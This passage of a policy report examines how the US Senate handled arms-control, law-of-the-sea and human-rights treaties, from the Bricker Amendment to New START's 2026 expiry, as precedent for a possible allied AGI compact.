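John Kerry, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held 12 hearings on New START, and the administration answered more than 900 written questions. Kerry postponed the committee's vote from August to September to give Republicans more time. The committee approved the treaty by 14 to 4, with three Republicans in favour. Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, supported the treaty throughout.

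So did the military leadership and Robert Gates, the Republican secretary of defence, whom Obama had kept on from George W. Bush's administration. In December Kissinger and four other former Republican secretaries of state published an article recommending approval. Kissinger's change of side since 1999 suggests that the contents of the two treaties mattered, at least to him.

Kyl, by then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, negotiated over funding for the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads. The administration promised them about $85 billion over ten years, including about $4 billion that it added to the first five years in November 2010 to win his support. The laboratory directors wrote that they were very pleased with the enlarged plan, a warmer endorsement than their predecessors had given the test ban.

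Kyl voted against the treaty anyway. As with Helms in 1997, the administration made concessions to an opponent without changing his position, but the money probably won votes from his colleagues. Lamar Alexander and Bob Corker, Tennessee's Republican senators, had both stressed modernisation and voted yes. The plan included a large new uranium plant at Oak Ridge in their state.

The promise was not fully kept. Congress appropriated less for 2012 than the plan called for, and in February 2012 the administration postponed a new plutonium building at Los Alamos by at least five years. Republicans accused Obama of breaking his word. A president can promise spending in exchange for treaty votes, but future Congresses may not provide the money.

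The other main dispute was over missile defence. The treaty's preamble noted a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and Article V barred both countries from converting long-range missile launchers to hold interceptors. The American armed forces had no plans to do this. But Russia had declared that it might withdraw if the United States expanded its missile defences, and many Republicans feared that future presidents would limit those defences to save the treaty.

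John McCain of Arizona proposed deleting the passage from the preamble. The deletion would have required new talks with Russia, and the Senate rejected it 59 to 37. Obama wrote to the Senate's leaders that he would go ahead with planned missile defences in Europe. The resolution of ratification then stated the American understanding that the treaty limited missile defences only through the rule in Article V. This gave senators the written assurance they wanted without requiring Russia's agreement.

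They treated Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons similarly. New START did not cover these weapons, of which Russia had many more than the United States. The resolution required the president to seek negotiations on them within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The president could meet this condition even if no agreement followed, unlike the conditions that would have kept the United States out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required results.

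The final debate lasted eight days. Democrats pressed for a vote before the new Senate convened in January 2011 because Republicans had gained six seats in the November elections. The Democrats and their two independent allies had 58 seats and needed nine Republican votes at full attendance. In the new Senate they would have needed 14, because they would have had only 53 seats. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, three of whom were about to leave the Senate.

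### The INF Treaty under Reagan

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It went further than New START in some ways, because it permanently abolished a whole class of weapons and introduced on-site inspections that the Soviet Union had long resisted. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988, with Helms among the five who voted against it.

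President Ronald Reagan's record of hostility to the Soviet Union made it hard to accuse him of weakness. Republicans could follow their own party's leader, and Democrats generally favoured arms control, so supporters did not have to win over a sceptical opposition. The treaty's terms were also favourable, since the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The vote fits the idea that Republican presidents find it easier to win consent for arms control, but the terms alone might have produced a large majority.

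### Where the treaties stand now

The test ban has never taken effect. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel are among those that have signed but not ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), the Russian government blames the United States for the treaty's failure to take effect.

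The test ban's monitoring network operates even though the Senate rejected the treaty, and North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century. This is evidence against the predictions of disaster that some of the treaty's supporters made in 1999. The United States also gets many of the treaty's benefits without being bound by it, which gives senators less reason to reconsider.

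In October 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. WTOP reported that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the tests would not include nuclear explosions. But in February 2026, another official said "equal basis" referred to what China and Russia were doing, and DiNanno accused both countries of secret tests. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the United States had still not set off a nuclear explosion by late September. A month earlier, the UN's disarmament chief had warned that any new test could start an arms race, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

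New START expired on 5 February 2026. Both countries had met its limits by 2018. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used the one extension the treaty allowed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation.

Putin offered to keep observing New START's central limits after it expired, but Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). DiNanno said the administration declined because the limits did not cover China's growing arsenal, Russia's new types of weapon or Russia's shorter-range weapons. Senators had told Obama in 2010 to close the gap on shorter-range weapons.

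ThePrint reported that New START's expiry left the United States and Russia with no binding limits on their strategic weapons for the first time in more than half a century. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no negotiations on new limits. The INF Treaty had already ended in 2019, when Trump withdrew from it after years of American complaints that Russia was violating it. He did not need the Senate's approval to withdraw.

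### What separated the two votes

| | Test ban, 1999 | New START, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No nuclear explosions | 1,550 deployed warheads on each side |
| Duration | Permanent | Ten years, with one extension of up to five |
| Foreign Relations Committee hearings | One day | Twelve hearings |
| Votes needed from outside the Democratic caucus, at full attendance | 22 | 9 |
| Votes won from outside it | 4 | 13 |

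The larger number of Democrats in 2010 explains much of the difference between the two results. A third of the Republicans who voted on New START supported it. If every Democrat and the same share of the 55 senators outside the Democratic caucus had supported a treaty like New START in 1999, it would have won about 63 votes and failed. But the party balance does not explain why the test ban won so few Republicans. At the 1999 rate of Republican support, the test ban would have won only three of the 42 Republicans in the 2010 Senate, or 61 votes in all if the whole Democratic caucus had supported it.

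The terms of the treaties probably explain much of the remaining difference. The test ban would have permanently ended nuclear testing, which some experts thought the country might need, while New START was temporary and allowed modernisation. Seven senators, including Lugar, opposed the test ban but supported New START, which shows that some Republicans would accept an arms treaty from a Democratic president.

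Serving military leaders endorsed both treaties, so their endorsement cannot explain why the Senate approved only one. The effect of the side payments is harder to judge. In 1999 the government was already funding the stewardship programme, so senators gained little new by voting for the test ban. In 2010 Republicans could see the budget rise while they negotiated. The laboratory directors were also more enthusiastic in 2010, but by then they had ten more years of results from the stewardship programme as well as more money.

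Two cases are too few to show how much the hearings mattered. Kerry could hold 12 hearings on New START because Democrats controlled the Senate and Lugar wanted the treaty to pass. Helms refused to hold hearings on the test ban, and Lott hurried the vote, because Republicans controlled the Senate and expected to defeat the treaty. A longer process in 1999 might have produced conditions that won over Lugar and Warner, but the treaty would still have needed 17 more votes.

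## The Law of the Sea Convention, never put to a vote

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets rules for almost every use of the oceans. It has been before the Senate since October 1994 but, unlike the test ban, has never received a floor vote. The Navy, large business groups and presidents of both parties supported it, and the Foreign Relations Committee recommended it twice. The European Union and 168 countries have joined.

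Much of the American dispute over the Convention has concerned the part that places deep seabed minerals under an international authority. That authority licenses mining, collects payments and shares the proceeds. An allied AGI compact would also put a valuable resource under shared control, so the seabed rules are a closer precedent than a weapons ban is.

### Rules for ships and rules for the seabed

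Governments negotiated the Convention from 1973 to 1982. Most of its 320 articles divide rights at sea between coastal countries and everyone else. A coastal country may claim a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles and controls the fish, oil and minerals out to 200. Foreign ships and aircraft, including military ones, may pass through international straits and move freely beyond the territorial sea. These rules suited the United States, which had long coastlines and a navy that operated worldwide.

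Part XI covers the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction and calls its resources "the common heritage of mankind". It created the International Seabed Authority, which has an Assembly of all members and a Council of 36. A company that wants to mine needs a member government's sponsorship and a contract from the Authority. The company must propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority reserves half of it for developing countries or the Enterprise, a mining business that the Authority would run.

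The original text also obliged members to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine, limited how much metal miners could produce, and required private miners to sell the Enterprise their technology on commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market.

### Reagan's refusal and the changes of 1994

Ronald Reagan declined to sign the Convention in 1982. His administration thought Part XI was hostile to free markets and feared that the Authority would become a costly bureaucracy with large revenues and too little control over its spending. The other major industrialised countries had similar objections and also stayed out, according to the State Department letter in the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994). Reagan accepted the rest of the Convention as existing law, and in March 1983 he claimed a 200-mile economic zone for the United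 States. The government also licensed four mining consortia under a 1980 American law.

New talks began in 1990, when the Cold War was ending, demand for seabed minerals had fallen, and few governments still defended central control of production. The talks produced the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, which overrides the original text wherever the two conflict.

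| Subject | 1982 text | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if the market does not supply it | No duty to sell, but members must cooperate when the Authority seeks help in buying it |
| The Enterprise | Members help finance its first mine | Members owe it no money, and it must begin with joint ventures |
| Production | The Authority sets limits | No limits, and world trade rules restrict subsidies |

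The Agreement also reserved a seat on the Council for the United States, if it joined. The seat belongs to the country that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect in November 1994, so the United States would keep it even if another country's economy became larger.

The seat did not come with a veto like the one in the UN Security Council. The Authority's Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision on substance needs two thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any of several groups called chambers can block it. The American seat is in a chamber of four large consumers of minerals, so the United States would need two of the other three to block a decision. It would need only one of them to protect a mining plan recommended by the Authority's technical commission, because the Council can reject such a plan only with a two-thirds vote that includes a majority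 in every chamber.

American influence over money was stronger. Financial decisions must be based on the recommendations of a 15-member Finance Committee, which decides questions of substance by consensus. The five largest contributors to the budget are guaranteed places on the committee, but only until the Authority can cover its administrative costs from other income. After that, each of four groups of countries is entitled to at least one place. The United States could therefore lose its guaranteed place just as mining began to produce substantial revenue, although it might still win a place through its group.

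Bill Clinton judged that the Agreement met the American objections and sent it to the Senate with the Convention on 7 October 1994. In the meantime, his administration planned to apply the Agreement provisionally. Provisional application let countries take part in the Authority before ratifying, but it had to end by November 1998.

### The objections that remained

The 1994 Agreement did not change a separate duty to pay royalties. Under Article 82 of the Convention, a country owes payments on oil, gas and minerals that it extracts from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. It owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. The rate is then 1 per cent, rising by a percentage point a year to 7 per cent. The Authority distributes the money to other members, with particular attention to poor and landlocked countries.

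Opponents objected to both the payment and the recipients. A statement published with Vote Smart's *Letter to Harry Reid, Majority Leader of the United States Senate* warned that billions of dollars would go to an "unaccountable" organisation and on to foreign entities, many of them "openly hostile" to the United States. The Convention partly addresses these objections by requiring the Council to agree by consensus on the rules for distributing the money. An American representative could hold up a distribution plan but not cancel the duty to pay.

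Another concern was that a member unable to settle a dispute over the Convention might have to accept a binding ruling from a court or arbitrators. The Convention lets countries exclude some subjects from such rulings, and the State Department recommended excluding all of them: sea boundaries, military activities, certain kinds of law enforcement, and matters before the UN Security Council. The department also recommended choosing arbitration over the Convention's new permanent tribunal.

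Senators who opposed the treaty thought this left too much exposed. In a letter quoted in TheBlaze's *No Backdoor Kyoto Protocol This Year* (2012), 31 of them feared that binding rulings could reach law enforcement, business operations and even non-military work aboard military vessels. Some opponents also expected environmental lawsuits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?*

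The Convention forbids reservations except where it expressly permits them, so the Foreign Relations Committee relied on declarations and understandings in the resolution it approved in 2007. One of these stated that each country alone decides which of its activities are military. Tom Connally had used the same device in 1946 to let the United States decide which disputes were domestic. The 2007 provision would have protected the Navy if arbitrators had accepted it, but it did nothing for private companies.

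### The committee votes of 2004 and 2007

The Convention soon faced Jesse Helms, the Foreign Relations Committee chairman who was also hostile to the chemical weapons treaty. Under Richard Lugar, the committee held two days of hearings in October 2003. It recommended the treaty by 19 votes to 0 on 25 February 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.N. Law of the Sea Convention and the United States*.

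The committee vote was unanimous, but opponents outside the committee were organising. That April, Jeane Kirkpatrick, who had been Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Convention had been "a bad bargain" and would weaken American self-government. The Republican leadership did not bring the Convention to the floor. It went back to the committee when that Congress ended, and the next Congress did not consider it.

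George W. Bush publicly urged the Senate to act in May 2007, when Democrats controlled the chamber. On 31 October the committee approved the treaty again, by 17 to 4. JURIST's *Law of the Sea treaty heads for full US Senate vote* (2007) reported that Lugar said the United States was weakening itself by staying out.

Republican leaders began seeking signatures from 34 senators before any debate, hoping to persuade Bush and the Democrats to postpone a vote, according to The Washington Times (2007). Jim DeMint of South Carolina said they had "a good shot" at reaching that number. The Senate never voted, so there is no roll call showing how many senators opposed the convention.

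Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, write that the Convention sometimes had the support of more than two thirds of the Senate, and they suggest that competition for floor time can stall even a treaty with enough votes. Their explanation is plausible for 2004, when the committee had backed the Convention unanimously. By late 2007 opponents were much closer to the third of the Senate they needed to block it, and may already have had it.

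### The 34 senators of 2012

Barack Obama's administration made the most determined attempt. John Kerry, the committee's chairman, opened hearings on 23 May 2012 with Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, Defence Secretary Leon Panetta and General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Six four-star generals and admirals testified in favour on 14 June. Two weeks later the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Petroleum Institute and the telephone company Verizon argued that joining would strengthen the economy.

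Heritage Action (2012), a conservative lobbying group that led the campaign against the treaty, called it a "radically new" legal regime. Thirty-one Republican senators signed a letter to Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, promising to vote no. On 16 July Johnny Isakson of Georgia, Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire announced their opposition separately, bringing the total to 34. The Associated Press noted in *Sea Treaty all but dead, 34 GOP senators oppose* that Portman and Ayotte were both possible running mates for Mitt Romney, the likely Republican presidential nominee.

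Democrats and their independent allies held 53 seats. With 34 of the 47 Republicans opposed, the treaty could have won at most 66 votes, one short of the 67 it needed. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, called the opposition purely political. She predicted that the Chamber of Commerce would find the missing votes after the November election, but the leadership never brought the treaty to the floor. Groves (2021) points out in *Key Treaties That Threaten American Sovereignty* that the treaty did not even receive a committee vote.

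The letters stopped the convention as a roll call would have, but opponents did not have to offer amendments, answer the admirals in debate or vote on the record. Because the Senate never began to bargain over a final text, supporters had little chance to find out what assurance might have won over even one senator.

### Why powerful supporters were not enough

Business support had less influence in 2012 than it had for the Chemical Weapons Convention, largely because companies had less to lose if the United States stayed out. Chemical exporters in 1997 had faced new trade restrictions, but companies in 2012 did not. They could go on shipping goods and laying cables as before, and drilling far offshore and deep-sea mining were mostly future business.

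Similarly, the armed forces wanted the Convention because it put their rights of passage in writing, but American ships were already exercising those rights. A senator could respect the admirals' advice and still think that rejecting it would do no immediate harm.

Supporters therefore had many endorsements but no emergency that required ratification, and opponents needed only a third of the Senate to block the treaty. Conservative groups lobbied hard against it, and the 2012 election gave Republicans another reason to deny Obama a success. That motive is hard to separate from sincere objections in 2012, but it cannot explain Kirkpatrick's testimony or the Republicans who resisted Bush in 2007.

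### Benefits without joining

The opponents' best argument was that the United States already had what it wanted. Customary international law consists of practices that countries generally follow because they accept them as law, and it binds even countries that have signed no treaty. Reagan had treated the Convention's rules on navigation and coastal zones as customary, and other countries had accepted American passage on that basis for decades. Opponents therefore saw no reason to pay royalties and accept binding arbitration to obtain the same rights. They told The Washington Times (2012) that the Navy and merchant fleet had long done fine without the Convention. In a letter quoted by Saving Seafood (2012), Portman and Ayotte wrote that "No international organization owns the seas" and expressed confidence that the country would continue to protect its navigational freedom.

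Supporters replied that custom is less secure than a treaty because it changes with what governments do and claim. If enough coastal countries restricted foreign warships and others accepted it, the rule could change. Bush argued that membership would give the United States "a seat at the table" when others interpreted the rules. Joining would also have secured a place on the Authority's Council and recognition of American mining claims on terms as good as those of earlier claimants.

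The record so far supports the opponents on navigation. The United States has spent more than four decades outside the Convention without losing its basic freedom to move ships and aircraft around the world. The customary law that protects this freedom might still weaken, but supporters were asking senators to accept definite drawbacks in order to reduce a risk that was uncertain.

The argument is weaker for mining. A mining company, unlike a ship in passage, needs an exclusive right to its site that other countries will respect. An American licence can stop another American company from mining there, but it does not oblige the Convention's members to stay away. This may have discouraged investment, although it cannot be the only reason American companies have not mined, because companies working under the Authority have not started commercial mining either.

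### American licences since 2025

Donald Trump's administration is now pursuing seabed mining outside the convention. The White House's *Executive Order 14285* (2025), signed on 24 April, told officials to speed up exploration licences and mining permits for the international seabed under the 1980 law. Its stated aims included securing minerals independently of foreign adversaries and countering China. It also requested a report on whether an international benefit-sharing system would be feasible, which suggests that the administration had not ruled out sharing on its own terms.

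The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, changed its rules in January 2026 so that companies can apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The legal reasoning in NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) is that the Authority regulates mining for countries that have joined the Convention, and since the United States has not, American law governs American citizens and companies.

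The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, is furthest along. NOAA certified its exploration application, and conservation groups sued on 30 September, saying the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on both its licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

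Other companies have followed. Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reports that companies have sought or obtained American rights to part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a mineral-rich stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. The area is about half as large as the one already designated for mining internationally. Some of these claims overlap with sites that the Authority has contracted to others or is holding for developing countries. No other government is known to accept such applications on its own.

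In November 2026, the administration also awarded the first exploration leases for deep-sea minerals in American waters, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Those leases do not conflict with the Authority's powers, which apply only beyond national jurisdiction.

The full Senate has still never voted on the Convention, and the new policy makes consent less likely. Joining would now mean asking American applicants to give up or renegotiate claims that their own government had encouraged. The policy also somewhat weakens the opponents' older argument. The United States relies on other countries to respect the Convention's navigation rules as customary law while it rejects the Convention's seabed rules, and some of those countries may see less reason to keep honouring the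 navigation rules.

### Why sharing the seabed was harder to accept

The United States had accepted common rules for the sea before the Convention, and is a party to four 1958 treaties on the territorial sea, the high seas, the continental shelf and fishing. Reagan accepted the Convention's navigation rules but rejected Part XI, and Portman and Ayotte called it an admirable goal to write those navigation rules down.

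Rules of navigation mostly require countries to leave one another's ships alone. The country with the most far-reaching navy gains much from that restraint and gives up little. A seabed authority, by contrast, has to decide who may mine, what they pay and who receives the money. In 1982 American companies were among the few with the technology to mine, so equal access would have taken away an advantage. Senators could also read the navigation rules before any vote, but they could not know what the seabed authority would decide in 20 years.

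Resistance to sharing had limits, since the United States had joined Intelsat, an international enterprise that ran communications satellites. In 2012, opponents objected to arbitration over ships and law enforcement as well as to the seabed provisions. The Convention came as a package, and no senator ever had the chance to vote for the navigation rules alone.

The 1994 changes satisfied other rich countries with technology and companies to protect, and Japan, Canada, Australia and the members of the European Union all joined. American negotiators had removed the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise, yet 34 senators still opposed the revised convention. A compact limited to close allies would answer their complaint about money reaching hostile governments, but not their objection to letting an outside body make binding decisions. Any promise to share model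 weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would also bring back the kind of technology transfer that the United States insisted on removing in 1994.

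## The disabilities convention, rejected in 2012 although it required little change

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires its members to prevent discrimination against disabled people in schools, jobs, health care and public places. It would have restricted the United States much less than the Law of the Sea Convention, because it required no royalty payments, gave no foreign body power over American decisions, and contained almost no requirements that American law did not already meet. The Senate still rejected it on 4 December 2012, when 61 senators voted in favour and 38 against, five short of the 66 votes it needed.

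### A treaty based on American law

Much of the Convention follows the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which bans discrimination by employers, local governments and businesses open to the public. Five Republican opponents accepted that the drafters had used American law to build the Convention's framework. Their dissent appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2012).

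George W. Bush's administration took part in the negotiations and joined the consensus that adopted the Convention in 2006. The administration said it would not sign because it considered disability a matter for domestic law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*. Barack Obama signed the Convention in 2009 and sent it to the Senate in May 2012. John Kerry later mistakenly told the Senate that Bush had signed it.

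The convention's best-known advocate was Bob Dole, a former Republican majority leader and presidential candidate whose war wounds had disabled him for life. George H. W. Bush, who had signed the 1990 Act, also supported it. Kerry counted 328 veterans' and disability organisations in favour. The US Chamber of Commerce backed it because American companies already met high standards and would gain if foreign competitors had to do the same.

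Members of the Convention report every four years to a committee of 18 experts, whose suggestions are not binding. A country can leave on one year's notice. Most amendments bind only the countries that ratify them. Amendments concerning the expert committee can bind every member, but only if members first adopt them by consensus, so the United States, as a member, could have blocked any it disliked.

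The Foreign Relations Committee added further protection in its resolution of ratification, which contained three reservations, eight understandings and two declarations. Several of these addressed particular fears.

| Fear | Condition in the resolution |
|---|---|
| Federal power would replace state law | The federal government need only take measures appropriate to the federal system |
| The treaty would regulate private life | The United States accepts no duty to regulate private conduct beyond what its own law requires |
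| The expert committee would dictate policy | Its recommendations do not bind the United States |
| Officials would overrule parents | A child's "best interests" means what it means in American law |
| The treaty would promote abortion | It concerns equal access to health care and does not address any particular procedure |
| Courts would enforce the treaty | It is not self-executing |

The second of these preserved, for example, the 1990 Act's exemption for employers with fewer than 15 workers. Another declaration stated that, given the reservations, American law already met or exceeded the treaty's obligations.

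### Home schooling, abortion and the expert committee

The Convention makes "the best interests of the child" a primary consideration in all actions concerning disabled children. Leaders of 40 conservative and religious groups wrote to senators that this standard would override parents' right to direct their children's education. Their letter, printed in the Congressional Record's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2012), cited a New Zealand law that lets an official send a child with special needs to a government-run school. But New Zealand passed that law in 1989, long before the Convention existed, so the example suggested that the treaty might permit such a law, not that it required one. The Justice Department told the committee that ratification would change no American law on how parents raise or educate their children.

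The campaign still reached senators. Jeff Sessions of Alabama said his office had received about 1,000 letters against the treaty and about 40 in favour.

The dispute over abortion concerned an article promising disabled people equal access to health care, including "sexual and reproductive health". The Convention never mentions abortion, but Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, had said in 2009 that reproductive health includes access to it. Marco Rubio of Florida proposed a condition stating that the treaty did not create or promote abortion rights. Democrats on the committee defeated it in a party-line vote, according to *Senate Rejects Controversial Disability Treaty*, an account by C-Fam, which opposed the Convention. If supporters were right about what the treaty meant, they would have given up little by accepting Rubio's wording. It might have won a few votes, although Rubio also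 doubted that the treaty would help disabled people abroad.

Mike Lee of Utah, a leader of the opposition, objected to the expert committee because, he said, similar bodies had gone far beyond their subjects, and one had criticised American detention policy at Guantánamo Bay. Kerry replied that the committee's recommendations would have "no legal effect in our state or federal courts". He cited a 2004 Supreme Court decision that treated a declaration of non-self-execution as conclusive. Lee argued that ratification could still help a treaty's rules become customary international law, which American judges sometimes cite, but admitted that he could not prove where this would happen. The Foreign Relations Committee accepted that the experts' statements might sometimes reflect customary law, but denied that they could create it. Lee's worry therefore had some basis, but the risk was remote.

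Lee and Jon Kyl had a better argument about the treaty's benefits. Lee asked why the United States should ratify it if it changed nothing. Kerry answered that the Convention would change other countries. As a member, the United States could nominate experts to the committee and press foreign governments to build ramps and open schools, which would help disabled Americans who travelled, including veterans. Kyl replied that China had ratified the Convention and was still considering a law permitting the indefinite detention of people suspected of mental disability. He also said that American law already gave other countries an example to follow. The Congressional Research Service considered the benefits for Americans and American businesses abroad unclear.

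The Senate's conditions could not solve this problem. The more firmly supporters promised that nothing would change at home, the more they had to rely on benefits abroad that they could not demonstrate. As with the Law of the Sea, a senator who voted no gave up little that anyone could measure.

### The vote

The Foreign Relations Committee approved the Convention by 13 votes to 6 in July 2012, with three Republicans in favour. One of them, Johnny Isakson, voted against it in December.

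By then many Republicans had also objected to the timing. In September, 36 of them had signed a letter asking Senate leaders not to take up any treaty in the "lame-duck" session between the November election and the new Congress. John McCain, who supported the Convention, pointed out that the letter opposed only considering treaties. The Hill's *Senate rejects United Nations treaty for disabled rights in a 61-38 vote* reported that he thought the signers were free to approve this one once the Senate had voted 61 to 36 to consider it. Kerry noted that the Senate had approved treaties in lame-duck sessions 19 times since the 1970s.

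Dole, who was 89 and had recently been in hospital, came to the Senate floor for the vote. Both senators from his home state, Kansas, voted no. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 219* lists 51 Democrats, two independents and eight Republicans in favour, and 38 Republicans against. The Congressional Research Service's figure of 55 Democrats and six Republicans in favour is wrong, as the names in the Congressional Record confirm. Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, was absent, but his vote could not have changed the result.

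Party pressure was strong. Concerned Women for America, a conservative group, warned senators that it would count the vote on its scorecard, and Kerry complained that fear of primary elections was distorting the Senate's politics. But hostility to Obama cannot explain all the opposition, because Bush's administration had already refused to sign the treaty for similar reasons.

### The Bricker Amendment

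Opponents of the disabilities convention often pointed out that the Constitution makes treaties "the supreme law of the land". Senators had fought over that clause in the early 1950s, when a campaign to amend the Constitution to limit treaties nearly succeeded.

The campaign's legal starting point was *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 Supreme Court decision. Courts had struck down federal rules on hunting migratory birds because the Constitution left the subject to the states. The United States then made a treaty to protect birds that crossed the Canadian border, Congress passed a law to carry it out, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Critics concluded that a president and two thirds of the Senate could use a treaty to give Congress powers it would otherwise lack.

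This worried few people until the United Nations began drafting human rights treaties. Opponents said the treaties would override the Bill of Rights and the powers of the states. Many also feared that they would force the United States to end racial segregation, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* describes as central to the campaign.

John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed a constitutional amendment in 1951. The version he introduced in January 1953 would have voided any treaty provision that conflicted with the Constitution and stopped treaties from changing domestic law until Congress passed legislation. It would have put the same limits on executive agreements. Bricker and his 63 co-sponsors made up exactly the two thirds of the 96-member Senate that he needed.

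President Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, opposed the amendment because it would weaken presidents in negotiations, although 45 of the Senate's 48 Republicans had sponsored it. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader, helped him defeat it. On 26 February 1954 Bricker's attempt to restore much of his original text failed by 50 votes to 42. Senators then voted 60 to 31 for a milder version by Walter George of Georgia, one vote short of the required two thirds.

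Bricker's supporters lost the vote but got much of what they wanted. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said the United States did not intend to join the human rights treaties the UN was drafting. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that an international agreement cannot override the Bill of Rights. When the Senate later began to approve human rights treaties, it attached conditions that kept them from changing American law on their own. Henkin (1995), in *U.S. Ratification of Human Rights Conventions*, called this the "ghost of Senator Bricker".

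The 2012 resolution gave opponents most of the protection Bricker had sought, but it could not overturn *Missouri v. Holland*. The home-schooling groups' letter mentioned Carol Anne Bond, whom federal prosecutors had charged under the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, although her crime was local. Her case was the groups' best evidence that a treaty could extend federal power in ways few senators had expected. In 2014, however, the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover what she had done.

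### The Genocide Convention, approved after 37 years

The Genocide Convention shows that conditions of this kind can win consent. The United Nations adopted the convention in 1948, and it requires countries that join to make genocide a crime and punish it. President Harry Truman sent it to the Senate in June 1949.

Critics of the Genocide Convention feared that foreign courts would try Americans without constitutional protections, or that hostile governments would bring false charges (Dole, 1986, *Genocide Convention*). The American Bar Association, which had also supported Bricker's amendment, opposed the treaty until 1976. William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, gave 3,211 speeches in favour of the treaty by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's count, often to an empty chamber.

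Jesse Helms blocked the treaty on the Senate floor in the autumn of 1984. The next year he and Richard Lugar, the committee's Republican chairman, agreed on eight conditions, two of which were reservations. One required American consent before the World Court could hear any genocide case involving the United States, and the other stated that nothing in the treaty required or authorised action prohibited by the Constitution. Helms then dropped his opposition, but five long-time supporters abstained in protest, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Senate Panel Votes 9-8 to Approve Genocide Convention*. According to the Congressional Research Service (1985), some committee members thought the conditions would make ratification an empty gesture. Britain later objected to both reservations.

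Ronald Reagan gave the treaty his full support after a public outcry over his visit to a German cemetery where Nazi officers were buried. Dole, then majority leader, brought it to the floor, and on 19 February 1986 the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 11, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 396*. The United States ratified it in late 1988, after Congress had made genocide a federal crime.

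The Genocide Convention won 22 more votes than the disabilities convention, even though it required a new American law and the disabilities convention did not. Dole supported both treaties, and both came with conditions that protected the Constitution. But by 1986 a leading opponent of the Genocide Convention had helped write its conditions and then accepted the treaty, whereas in 2012 no leading opponent vouched for the disabilities convention's conditions. A Republican president also wanted the Genocide Convention, and staying out of it visibly hurt the United States because the Soviet Union used the refusal as propaganda.

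Supporters tried again in 2014, adding an understanding that nothing in the Convention limited parents' right to teach their children at home. The committee approved the Convention by 12 votes to 6, but the added understanding had not produced a deal with the opponents, and the full Senate did not consider the Convention before that Congress ended. Comparing it with the Genocide Convention is somewhat unfair, though, because that treaty had failed for decades before the Senate approved it in 1986.

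### Whether security treaties are different

Some senators seem to judge human rights treaties differently from security treaties. Five Republicans who voted for New START in 2010 voted against the disabilities convention in 2012: Lamar Alexander, Thad Cochran, Bob Corker, Isakson and Mike Johanns. Their votes would have been just enough to approve it. McCain and John Barrasso of Wyoming opposed New START but supported the disabilities convention. Growing conservative pressure on Republicans between 2010 and 2012 may explain some of the five votes, but it does not explain McCain's or Barrasso's.

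The dissenting members of the Foreign Relations Committee wrote that a treaty should "advance a specific U.S. security or economic interest", and that the disabilities convention was not essential to either. Supporters of an allied AGI compact could say that it served both, which would give senators a stronger reason to vote yes than Kerry could offer. But opponents in 2012 also complained about the power of a foreign committee, which they greatly exaggerated, since it could only make suggestions. That complaint would be accurate if a compact gave allies a binding vote over an American project.

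## Agreements made without the two-thirds vote: Intelsat, the WTO and the Paris Agreement

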